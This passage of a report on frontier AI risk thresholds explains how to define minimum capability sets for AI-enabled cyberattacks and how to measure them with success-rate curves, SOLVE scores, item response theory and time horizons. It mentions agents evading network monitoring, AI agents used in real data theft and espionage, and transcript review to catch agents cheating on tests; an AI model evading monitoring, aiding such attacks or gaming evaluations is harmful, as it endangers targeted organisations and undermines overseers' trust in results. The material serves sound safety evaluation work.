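The two mixtures contain the same levels as the two dangerous systems, in different combinations, so the two pairs must have the same total score. But the dangerous systems must both reach the cutoff and the mixtures must both fall below it, which is impossible because it would give the dangerous systems a higher total.

This is an instance of a general theorem in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) about rules with yes-or-no criteria. A weighted sum can reproduce such a rule if and only if no group of accepted cases has the same total on every criterion as an equally large group of rejected cases.

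Ersek Uyanık counted how many rules can be expressed with weights when each criterion is either passed or failed. With up to three criteria, all of them can. With four, 18 of the 167 possible rules cannot. The simplest of these accepts either of two separate pairs, such as a threat that requires either both exploitation and lateral movement or both social engineering and evasion. With six criteria, weights can express only 3.12% of the possible rules. These figures count every logically possible rule equally, and real threats may follow the simpler ones more often. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that suitable weights exist.

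Weights work for a threat with a single path if the developer scores whether the system meets each minimum instead of using raw capability levels. Ding and colleagues note that an additive score can imitate a rule with one list of minimums. The developer gives one point for each minimum the system meets and sets the cutoff at the number of minimums. Adding raw levels fails because a very high level in one capability can make up for a zero in another.

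Weighted scores are also useful when nobody needs a yes-or-no answer. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees how important various cognitive capabilities are for their work, and combined the answers with the measured capabilities of six AI systems. They warn that the scores don't test whether a system is good enough for a task, and recommend using them to choose where to run a trial. A company can stop a trial if it picked the wrong task, but a developer that wrongly clears a dangerous model may be unable to correct the mistake.

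### How far a system is from the nearest path

The rule gives only a yes or no, and a developer may also want to know how close a system came. One measure is the margin. For each path, the assessor subtracts the required level from the system's level in every capability the path needs and takes the smallest result. The margin is the largest of these figures over all the paths:

margin = maximum over paths i of the minimum over required capabilities j of (cⱼ − rᵢⱼ)

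| System | Path A | Path B | Path C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −3 | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Y | −3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Z | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A margin of 0 or more means that at least one path is open. The minimum corresponds to "and", and the maximum to "or". *Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) applies the same idea to machines. A machine that needs all its parts is in the same state as its worst part, while one whose parts can stand in for one another is in the same state as its best part.

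The assessor should leave out capabilities that a path doesn't need. For example, a system with V10, S0, L10 and E10 has four levels to spare on path A. If the assessor included social engineering with a minimum of 0, the smallest difference between the system's levels and the path's requirements would be 0 − 0 = 0, and the system would wrongly seem to have only just reached the path.

The size of the margin means little unless the scales are comparable. Suppose the testers had graded evasion in steps a third as large. Z would then be at level 9 in evasion and path A would require level 12, so Z would miss A by three levels. Z misses path C by only two, so C would become the nearest path, although neither the system nor the threat had changed. This kind of relabelling doesn't change the verdict, because Z still falls short on both scales.

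Testers could make the levels more comparable by tying them to the same standard. Prunty and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 5 for each of their 18 capabilities, based loosely on how many people could meet each level. Most adults would meet a demand at level 1, and only a small minority would meet one at level 5. However, AI systems aren't necessarily slow to learn skills that are rare among people. They might gain one level within a month in exploitation but take a year to do so in social engineering.

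Even with comparable scales, the margin doesn't show how many capabilities fall short. Z misses path A only on evasion, while a system with V5, L4 and E3 misses all three of that path's minimums but has the same margin of −1. Reporting the shortfalls themselves is therefore more informative. For Z, the developer would learn that one more level of evasion would meet path A's requirements, and could retest evasion whenever it updates the model.

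### When one strength makes up for another weakness

The any-one-set rule assumes that a system can't make up for a shortfall in one capability by exceeding the minimum in another, but real attackers sometimes can. An agent that moves fast enough may not need to hide, and one that is very good at deceiving people might persuade an administrator to grant it wide access, so that it has less moving to do.

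*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) treats whether one capability can make up for another as a question to settle for each task. That wasn't possible in its own tasks, so it often multiplied the probabilities of handling each demand. Multiplication still allows a limited trade-off. A system that handles two demands with probabilities of 90% and 40% does as well as one that handles each with a probability of 60%, since both systems succeed 36% of the time. But a system that can't handle one of the demands at all will always fail.

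The any-one-set rule can handle trade-offs if the assessor adds a requirement set for each one. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a student can solve a problem with a proficiency of 0.2 in one skill, or with only 0.1 in that skill and 0.3 in a second. Path C covers a similar trade-off in the data theft. It requires two more levels of exploitation and two more of lateral movement than path A, but no evasion. If path C were not on the list, the assessor would clear a system with V8, L7 and E0.

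Such a trade-off could change the rating of System Z, which is one level above path A's requirement for exploitation and one level below its requirement for evasion. If experts judge that an agent could use its better exploits to avoid some of the monitoring, the assessor should add a set with V7, L5 and E3. Z would then be risky, even though its test results had not changed.

In principle, the assessor can express any trade-off as a list of minimal sets, provided there are finitely many levels and more capability never makes a system less dangerous. More capability might sometimes make a system safer, for instance if a smarter model is better at recognising an attack and refusing to help. But capability levels don't measure refusals, so this belongs in the assessment of safeguards.

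The drawback is that the list can get long. If exploitation and evasion were perfectly interchangeable, so that an attack required only that the two levels add up to 10, the list would need 11 sets, from V0 with E10 to V10 with E0. If all four capabilities were interchangeable and the system needed an average of 5, the list would reach the limit of 891 sets, and a weighted sum would be far better. Capabilities don't seem to be this interchangeable in attacks on computer networks. An agent that can't move between machines won't reach the data by being more persuasive, unless the person it persuades can reach the data for it, which would be a separate path.

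A few extra sets are probably enough in most cases, but the assessor has to find out which ones, and just asking experts for minimum levels may not reveal them. Ding and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people often chose products with features they had called unacceptable. In the same way, an expert who says that an agent needs E4 may be imagining one whose other skills are ordinary. For each minimum, the assessor should therefore ask whether an agent one or two levels below it could still succeed if it were excellent at everything else.

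## Setting the minimum level for each capability

The requirement sets in the data-theft example used invented numbers. In a real assessment, an assessor has to decide what level each path requires. An assessor who requires V6 for path A will clear some dangerous systems if V5 is enough, and will flag harmless ones if the path takes V8.

### Which capabilities to set minimums for

A path may depend on a dozen capabilities, and few evaluators can test them all thoroughly. Gekker and colleagues recommend prioritising bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, and abilities that let an attack grow much larger.

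An assessor needs to treat scale separately under the any-one-set rule. A fraudster who already writes convincing messages doesn't need an AI system to deceive one victim, so a path to that harm would list no minimum for writing. But a system that writes 100,000 such messages a day could turn a local fraud into a national one. The assessor can list this larger harm as its own threat model, with minimums for both volume and quality.

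Capabilities the attacker already has need no testing, but they should stay on the full list for the path because they will matter in a scenario with a less skilled attacker.

### Finding the bottlenecks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) estimates the cost of each phase of a cyberattack to find bottlenecks. The team used 12,000 AI-related incidents to choose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and zero-day attacks. They drew up a first list of bottlenecks from the security company Mandiant's records of real breaches.

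Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to study 13 very damaging attacks that took place between 2010 and 2023. For each phase of an attack, an expert estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat. To keep the estimates comparable, the experts imagined a colleague of median skill working without AI. Two experts reviewed each of seven attacks, and one expert reviewed each of the other six, with anonymous feedback from a second. They converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

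| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
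| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

A single attack, the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, accounts for most of the $525,000. Without it, the average cost of that phase falls to $16,500 and its share to 11%.

These figures suggest where AI could save attackers the most money, which helps in deciding what to test, but they don't show what level of capability a system needs. They also describe costs to a skilled person, and AI systems may find different tasks difficult. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points to such a mismatch between two earlier studies. In one, AI was estimated to help most with getting in and running malicious code during a ransomware attack on a small company. In the other, AI agents carrying out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network had the most trouble later, when they had to move between machines and get data out. The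 difference may partly reflect the agents' goal, which was to take over the network rather than hold files to ransom.

An attack can also fail at a phase that takes few resources. Installation took only 3% of the resources on average, but an agent that can't do it won't get any further. If the threat is an AI system acting alone, the assessor therefore needs to set a minimum for every essential capability, no matter how few resources people spend on it.

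Anterola and colleagues divide biological threats into six stages. They observe that language models help most with information, especially in planning, while obtaining materials, preparing an agent and delivering it depend more on equipment and hands-on skill. To meet the threshold they sketch, a model would have to help significantly at those later stages, because further help with planning does little for someone who can't carry them out.

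### What makes a minimum usable

Gekker and colleagues give three tests of a good capability threshold, and a minimum in a requirement set should pass them too:

- Evaluators can measure it reasonably conveniently.
- It corresponds closely to the threat, so there is a reason to think that a system that reaches it makes the harm more likely.
- Experts who look at the results can easily agree on whether the system has reached it.

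In the example of insiders who might attack critical infrastructure, a reasonable minimum is the ability to write malicious code that spreads through the network without alerting the security products that operators in that jurisdiction have to use. The ability to write any malicious code at all would correspond poorly to the threat, because basic security products might catch the code before it did damage.

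Many published thresholds are so vague that experts would disagree about whether a model had reached them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026) criticise developers for using words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them. They found a few exact figures. The AI company Magic refers to a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure, and Meta refers to flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

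Even an exact figure is hard to interpret without the test conditions. Anterola and colleagues report that agents' performance on the simulated network improved by up to 59% when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. Two evaluators with different budgets could therefore disagree about whether the same system reaches the minimum level.

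### Ways to choose the level

Past attacks are the most concrete guide. If a group of modest skill has completed a path, the minimum can't be higher than that group's skill. But investigators often know more about what attackers did than about how skilled they were, and this method can't help with a path that nobody has tried.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a different comparison with attackers, in which the threshold is set above what they can already do. Amazon, for instance, considers in its framework what a model adds to other public research and tools. This comparison shows whether a system makes attackers more capable, but not whether it could complete the path. A system no better than an ordinary criminal might still matter, because its user could run thousands of copies at once. It seems best to list what the path requires in the requirement set, and to use the comparison with existing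 attackers when estimating how much risk the system adds.

Another option is to set the minimum at some percentile of human experts' performance. This is easy to explain and works well for tasks that experts are known to manage and most other people aren't. It works badly once every leading model has passed the mark, because it no longer distinguishes between them. Anterola and colleagues report that experts average about 22% on a test of practical virology knowledge. GPT-4o, released in 2024, already scored about 30%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52%. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the expert average as a precondition that can't trigger anything by itself. A high score on written questions also doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

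The choice of percentile is also a judgement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting the minimum well below expert level, perhaps halfway to it, especially for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. Nobody can withdraw such a model after release, and users can easily remove its safeguards.

Assessors can also ask experts directly what a path requires. Anterola and colleagues consider this a central source for biological threats because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times. For the same reason, nobody can check the experts' answers against real attacks. Cyber experts can draw on decades of incidents. For biological threats, Anterola and colleagues want panels to include people who know weapons, people who know defences and people who can interpret AI tests.

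When experts disagree about the levels a path requires, the assessor can keep their answers as alternative requirement sets until the experts settle the disagreement. Suppose one expert thinks path A takes V5 and L7, while another thinks it takes V7 and L5. Averaging their answers to V6 and L6 would clear a system with V5 and L7, which the first expert considers dangerous. Using the lower level for each capability, V5 and L5, would flag systems that neither expert considers dangerous.

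The most ambitious method starts from a limit on harm and works back to a capability. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks a year by the probability of success and the harm from each success. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success causes $2 million in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If society will accept at most another $100 million a year because of AI, and nothing else changes, the success rate can rise to 10%.

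Suppose an AI agent must break in, move through the network and get the data out. If it succeeds at each of the last two steps half the time, it needs to break in 40% of the time to succeed overall 10% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1). The minimum level for exploitation is then the level at which tests predict a 40% success rate at breaking in. If the agent succeeded at each of the other steps 80% of the time, it would need to break in only about 16% of the time. The assessor would have to list several sets of requirements to express this trade-off.

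This method ties every minimum to actual harm, but someone has to set the limit on risk first. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI describes unacceptable scenarios without giving a maximum risk in terms of probability and severity. The calculation also needs good data. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and present most of their other inputs as illustrations. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says limits on risk are the most directly linked to harm but hard to put into practice.

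Anterola and colleagues base their lowest cyber threshold on a simpler test, whether a model can ever complete the whole 32-step attack. They write that this threshold would stand even if their harm figures changed. The first two models to complete the attack were released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

For cyberattacks, it probably makes sense to ask experts for the minimums on each path, lower any that a less capable attacker has already shown to be too high, and use the harm calculation to find out which numbers matter most. For biological threats, there is less to check the experts' estimates against, so a wider safety margin seems justified.

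### What the attacker already has

A path's minimums describe what the whole attack takes, and the AI system only has to supply what the attacker lacks. Suppose that a criminal group in the data-theft example already has L7 and E6, so it can move through networks and stay hidden without help:

| Path | What the attack takes | What the AI must supply |
|---|---|---|
| A | V6, L5, E4 | V6 |
| B | S5, L5, E6 | S5 |
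| C | V8, L7 | V8 |

Path C is now redundant, because any system that reaches V8 has also reached V6. System X (V5, S9, L2, E3) couldn't complete any path by itself, but this group can use it to trick an employee and then do the rest of path B without it. System Z (V7, S2, L5, E3) makes path A possible for the group. All three systems are therefore dangerous when this group uses them, although only System Y was dangerous by itself.

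If aⱼ is the attacker's own level in capability j, the any-one-set rule becomes:

there is at least one path i such that max(cⱼ, aⱼ) ≥ rᵢⱼ for every capability j.

This assumes that people and the AI system can divide the work cleanly, which can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Passing the work back and forth may take too long on a path that depends on speed. But a person and a system both at L4 may reach L5 together. Evaluators can measure such combinations in trials where people work with the system. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials on biological protocols, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the company's threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences may be due to chance.

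Jackson and colleagues complain that developers often leave it unclear whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert user. Real attackers include both. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Microsoft's framework covers both kinds of user in its Critical level, which a model reaches if it gives low-skilled attackers meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or if it enables well-resourced experts to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

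Attackers also need facilities and materials, as well as skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that information may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory or dangerous materials. Raman and colleagues agree that a novice's access to such information might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of using it, but they still recommend a cautious threshold because estimates of that chance aren't reliable.

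### Help from tools and other AI systems

An attacker may get a missing capability from a tool, a hired specialist or a second AI system. Suppose a free model, W, has V2, S2, L5 and E6. Neither W nor System X can complete any path alone, but someone who uses X to deceive an employee and W for everything else can complete path B. If two teams test the models separately, each will correctly report that its model can't complete any path, even though the attack is possible.

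Raman and colleagues warn that testing models one at a time can understate risk in this way. They cite research by Mangal and colleagues in which a group of open-source models did better on various tasks than single models with specialised training. Raman and colleagues also want testers to be able to add tools and further training that users could foreseeably add. The assessor can do something similar in the formula above by raising aⱼ to the highest level the attacker could get from any available source.

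A verdict then depends partly on other people's products. If W comes out a year after System X, path B becomes available to X's users even though X hasn't changed.

### Keeping the minimums up to date

New tools such as W reduce the capability an AI system needs to carry out an attack, and better defences increase it. If companies install software that detects more intrusions, path A might require E6 instead of E4. The assessor should raise the minimum only for targets that have the new software, because a hospital with old computers may be as exposed as before. Raman and colleagues note that software patches are often quicker and cheaper than new physical defences against biological and similar weapons. Minimums for cyberattacks may therefore need to be revised more often.

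Some developers also define thresholds relative to a baseline, which can move. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a baseline fixed at a certain date with one based on whatever is available now. A moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. For example, if each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more effective than the one before, each step may look insignificant, but the total increase is 63%.

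A fixed baseline prevents this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical threats, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. But a developer that keeps an old baseline may fall behind less careful competitors. The comparison also becomes harder to test, because evaluators need people who can work as if it were still 2021.

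A moving baseline can also mislead an assessor who uses requirement sets. Once W is available, a new model with L5 and E6 may seem to add nothing. But with W available, path B requires only S5 from the AI, so a new model that is good only at deceiving people becomes dangerous. The assessor should therefore check what a new model adds in combination with existing ones, as well as whether it outperforms them.

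Gekker and colleagues recommend estimating in advance how long a set of tests will stay relevant. They also suggest including some tests below the threshold, so that evaluators can see a system approaching it. Google DeepMind took a similar step on April 17, 2026, when it added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

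Developers mostly revise their own thresholds. They know their systems best, but they also have a reason to raise a minimum that their next model would meet. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" met the literal wording of its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons (Anterola et al.). It said it would probably revise the wording, which it considered a poor match for the risk it had in mind. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change corrects a bad definition or weakens a commitment.

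In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Independent experts could revise the minimum capabilities each path requires, using incident reports and developers' test results, while governments decide how much harm is acceptable. The experts could review the minimums on fixed dates and after any major incident, new tool or change in defences. If the minimums change while a model is being tested, evaluators should publish the verdict under both the old and the new minimums, so that readers can see whether the revision changed it.

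## Measuring capability levels

A requirement such as V6 is useful only if evaluators can tell whether a system has reached level 6 in exploitation. Irregular derives the level from a series of steadily harder tests. Each test should require clearly stated capabilities, have a well-defined difficulty, be easy to score and be repeatable under the same controlled conditions.

### Reading a level off the success rates

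Suppose evaluators have ten exploitation tests at each of eight difficulties and run every test five times. That makes 50 attempts at each difficulty:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 49 | 46 | 35 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Success rate | 100% | 98% | 92% | 70% | 40% | 16% | 4% | 0% |

The curve of these results has the three zones that Irregular describes. The system nearly always succeeds up to difficulty 3, its success rate drops between 4 and 6, and it almost always fails from about 7 onwards. The evaluators have chosen a 10% success rate as the threshold for the capability level, and the curve crosses it between difficulty 6 (16%) and difficulty 7 (4%). Since 10% is halfway between these two rates, the level is 6.5. With a 50% threshold, the crossing would be two thirds of the way from difficulty 4 to difficulty 5, and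 the level would be about 4.7.

Suppose these are the results of System W (not the free model W in the previous section), which also has S2, L5 and E4. Path A of the data theft requires V6, L5 and E4. W meets all three minimums at the 10% crossing, so path A is open, but at the 50% crossing it falls more than a level short on exploitation. Paths B and C are closed to W in either case, so the verdict depends only on the choice of rate.

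A minimum therefore has to state a success rate as well as a difficulty. If the expert who chose V6 was imagining an agent that breaks in half the time, the evaluators should use the 50% crossing. Low success rates also compound on paths with several steps. An agent that succeeds at each of three independent steps 10% of the time would complete the path only once in 1,000 tries.

### When a low success rate is enough

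An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Some attackers can make that many. If they have a copy of the victim's software, they can look for flaws and test exploits on their own machines without the victim noticing. Criminals who don't mind which company they rob can try 20 companies.

Repeated attempts are much harder inside a victim's network, where one mistake may set off an alarm and end the attack. In biological work, a failed attempt can use up scarce materials and weeks of time. The 10% crossing may therefore suit exploitation, and 50% or more lateral movement and evasion, as long as the experts set each minimum with the corresponding success rate in mind.

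The 88% also depends on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the nonprofit METR, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With twenty attempts at each task, it would therefore solve about two thirds of them, whereas it would solve nearly all of them if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

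A 10% success rate could mean that a system always passes one test in ten and never passes the other nine. If so, extra attempts wouldn't help against a target the system can't handle, but they would still help an attacker who can move on to other targets until the system meets one it can handle. Evaluators can show whether this is the case by publishing the results of each test separately.

### Scoring difficulty with SOLVE and SOLVE+

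Capability levels also depend on how evaluators rate the difficulty of each test. One way to rate a task is to measure how long people take to solve it. Cybench, a collection of puzzles from security competitions, uses the fastest team's time. Irregular argues that holding a new competition for every new task is expensive, and that times from different competitions are hard to compare because the teams differ in skill. Designers can instead judge the difficulty themselves, but one may rate a task "hard" that another would rate "medium".

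Irregular's SOLVE system scores the difficulty of security tasks. An evaluator answers set questions about how hard it is to understand the code, find the flaw and write a working exploit, and about how much specialist knowledge the task takes. Each of these four factors gets a score from 0 to 10, and a formula combines the scores into a total close to the highest of them. A newcomer to security research can usually solve tasks that score below 4. Tasks that score from 4 to 6.9 require an experienced researcher, those from 7 to 8.9 require an expert, and those from 9 up require the very best researchers.

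A SOLVE score applies to a complete task, including what the solver knows at the start. The same flaw scores lower if the solver can read the source code or gets a hint. A minimum of V6 for attackers who have the source code is therefore a different requirement from a minimum of V6 for attackers who don't, and the tests for each have to give the same access to the source code that those attackers would have.

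To check the system, Irregular scored 16 puzzles from a 2023 competition with more than 2,000 registered teams. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a puzzle and 72% of the variation in the fastest solving time (both on logarithmic scales). Those two measures explain only 88% of each other's variation, so a scoring system is unlikely to do much better. However, the sample was small, and Irregular both chose and scored the puzzles.

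Every question in SOLVE requires judgement, and Irregular accepts that two experts may score the same task differently. The scorer must also know the flaw and the intended solution, so evaluators can't use SOLVE to rate a search for a flaw that is still unknown. To test whether a model can find zero-days, they have to use flaws that they know about and the model doesn't. The scores measure difficulty for people, and Irregular expects that difficulty for AI systems may differ.

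SOLVE+ extends the method to whole operations. Irregular splits an operation into steps and scores up to five capabilities at each: finding flaws, developing exploits, reconnaissance, social engineering and operational security, which includes staying hidden. It scores planning once for the whole operation. Written guidelines describe what each score means. For example, for the breadth of reconnaissance, a task scores 0 if it gives the solver the exact target, 3 if the solver has to combine a few related sources, and 10 if the target is actively working against reconnaissance. A colleague reviews the scores before Irregular uses a new scenario.

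Each capability score is itself a weighted average of narrower scores, so it can also hide the hardest part of a task. With equal weights, a task that scores 9, 3 and 3 on the three parts of reconnaissance gets a 5, the same as a task that scores 5 on all three. A system that is good enough for the second task may fail at the first because it can't do the part that scores 9.

Irregular combines the capability scores within a step by the formula

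step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)),

where the c's are the n capability scores. The hardest capability dominates. For example, 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security give a step score of 3.2. The same formula combines the steps, and Irregular then adds a fifth of the planning score. Ten steps that each score 3.0 come to 5.3 even before planning, although a newcomer could manage any one of them. An assessor who wants a requirement set should therefore ignore the total and work from the separate capability scores.

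The requirement set must also use only capabilities that the tests measure. SOLVE+ does not score lateral movement separately, because Irregular treats it as a mixture of reconnaissance (finding login details inside the network) and operational security (using them without raising an alarm). An assessor who used SOLVE+ for the data theft would have to replace every L in the table of paths with minimums for those two capabilities.

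### Other scales

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. In its common form, the probability that a system passes a test is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. The computer finds the values that best fit the results of many systems on many tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight benchmarks, mostly of how models respond to harmful requests. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. Savings like that would be welcome in cyber evaluations, where a single attempt can be expensive.

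Evaluators can use this method to get levels for the any-one-set rule if they fit it separately to the tests for each capability. If they fit it to all the tests at once, as in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, they get a single number that can't be compared with a requirement set. The scale also depends on which systems took the tests. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, points out that the scale shifts whenever new models are added to the comparison. Evaluators would have to restate any minimum on that scale each time, unless they kept the old difficulty values fixed.

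METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It fits a curve to a model's success rates and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%, called the time horizon. This is the crossing rule with hours in place of difficulty levels. Hours are easy to understand, but METR's tasks mix software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 12-hour horizon can't show whether a system meets V6 or L5. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calculates a horizon for cyber tasks alone, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* does the same with five public benchmarks, but even these horizons cover several skills at once.

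Evaluators could calculate a separate horizon for each capability. That would probably work for exploitation, where harder flaws tend to take longer to find. It would work less well for evasion, because moving through a network unnoticed may take an expert no longer than moving through it noisily.

The closest match to a requirement set is in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). It rates every task from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales, according to how much the task demands of an ability such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A system's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only tasks on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, gets 4.3 for the natural sciences. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest tasks would lower its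 average score from 62% to below 40% but leave the 4.3 unchanged. Adding other models to the study would not change the 4.3 either.

Zhou and colleagues then compare abilities with demands one by one. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its high third ability can't make up for that. A system fails to meet a requirement set in the same way, by falling short on any one requirement.

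None of the 18 scales measures exploitation or evasion, so an assessor would need to add scales for these before using the set for cyberattacks. The instructions for rating tasks are public, and Zhou and colleagues expect others to add scales. GPT-4o rated the tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. *Scales++* (2025) has already reused the approach to pick small sets of test questions. For now, the most practical choice for cyber threats is probably to give each capability its own SOLVE-style difficulty score and success-rate curve.

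### Tasks that a system can solve in two ways

All these methods assume that evaluators know which capabilities a success depended on. That assumption is doubtful when a task has more than one solution. If a test network contains both a gullible employee and a vulnerable website, an agent could get in through social engineering or exploitation, and evaluators can't tell from the result alone which it used.

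Psychologists had the same problem with schoolwork. A student can work out 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 by borrowing one from the 4 and calculating 3 16/12 − 2 7/12, or by converting both numbers to improper fractions and calculating 52/12 − 31/12. Both methods require basic subtraction and simplifying, but the first also requires borrowing and separating whole numbers from fractions, while the second requires converting mixed numbers. The usual model of such tests assumed a single list of necessary skills for each problem. *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis* (de la Torre and Douglas, 2008) presents a model that allows several lists. Under this model, which follows the any-one-set rule but allows for lucky guesses and slips, a student is equipped for the problem if they have every skill on at least one list.

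A correct answer is then evidence for the two shared skills but leaves the others open. A wrong answer is evidence that the student is missing at least one skill on each list. *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the 2008 model can't show which strategy a student used. The paper's own model estimates how common each strategy is, but the paper tests it on simulated groups of 500 to 2,000 students, and an AI evaluator rarely has that many systems to compare.

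Evaluators can record everything an agent does. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center uses language models to read these records and flag unintended solutions. The same kind of review could label each success with the route the agent took. Evaluators could more simply close the other route. For example, if they remove the employee from a test network, an agent that still gets in must have exploited a flaw.

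### Single-skill and end-to-end tests

Tasks that need several skills cause a related problem. Suppose one test requires only exploitation and another requires exploitation followed by lateral movement. An agent that can't exploit anything fails both, and evaluators learn nothing about its lateral movement. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification* (Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying, 2013) explains that a test can distinguish every possible combination of skills only if each skill has at least one question that requires it alone. Without such questions, the analysis relies on prior assumptions, sometimes with absurd results. For example, on one set of fraction problems, the standard model often classified students who got every problem wrong as having most of the skills.

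Their result is about skills that a student either has or lacks. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) deals with partial mastery, which is closer to a capability level, but also relies on single-skill questions. Its guarantee covers an English test with at least three such questions for each of three skills, but not the fraction problems, which involve eight skills and have only three single-skill questions out of 20.

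Evaluators can measure an AI agent's capabilities separately by setting up each test so that only one capability is in doubt. To test lateral movement, for example, they can start the agent on a machine inside the network with a working account, so it doesn't have to break in. The results give a level for each capability, as the any-one-set rule requires. However, an agent that does well on every separate step may still lose track of its plan over a long operation, or use a noisy method early on that gets it caught later.

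An end-to-end test, such as the catch-all test described earlier, measures a whole path at once. A success is evidence of capability even if the assessor set the minimums wrongly, but a failure may come from one step being too hard or from the number of steps. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise of ten simple additions. A student who gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder.

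Tests of separate capabilities and end-to-end tests are most informative together. Suppose that, in separate tests, an agent breaks in on 60% of attempts, moves through the network on 50%, and gets the data out on 80%. If nothing else mattered, it should complete the whole theft 24% of the time. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, the requirement set probably lacks a capability, such as planning. If it succeeds 50% of the time, it may have found a route that nobody listed, or the separate tests may have been harder than the steps of the real attack. Scoring each step of the end-to-end test, as SOLVE+ does, would help evaluators find the cause.

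### Why a measured level can be wrong

Chance alone can noticeably change a measured level. If System W had passed five instead of eight of its 50 attempts at difficulty 6, its level would have been 6.0 instead of 6.5. Repeating the same ten tests more times would only partly reduce the uncertainty, because another set of ten might have suited W better or worse. METR considers its choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

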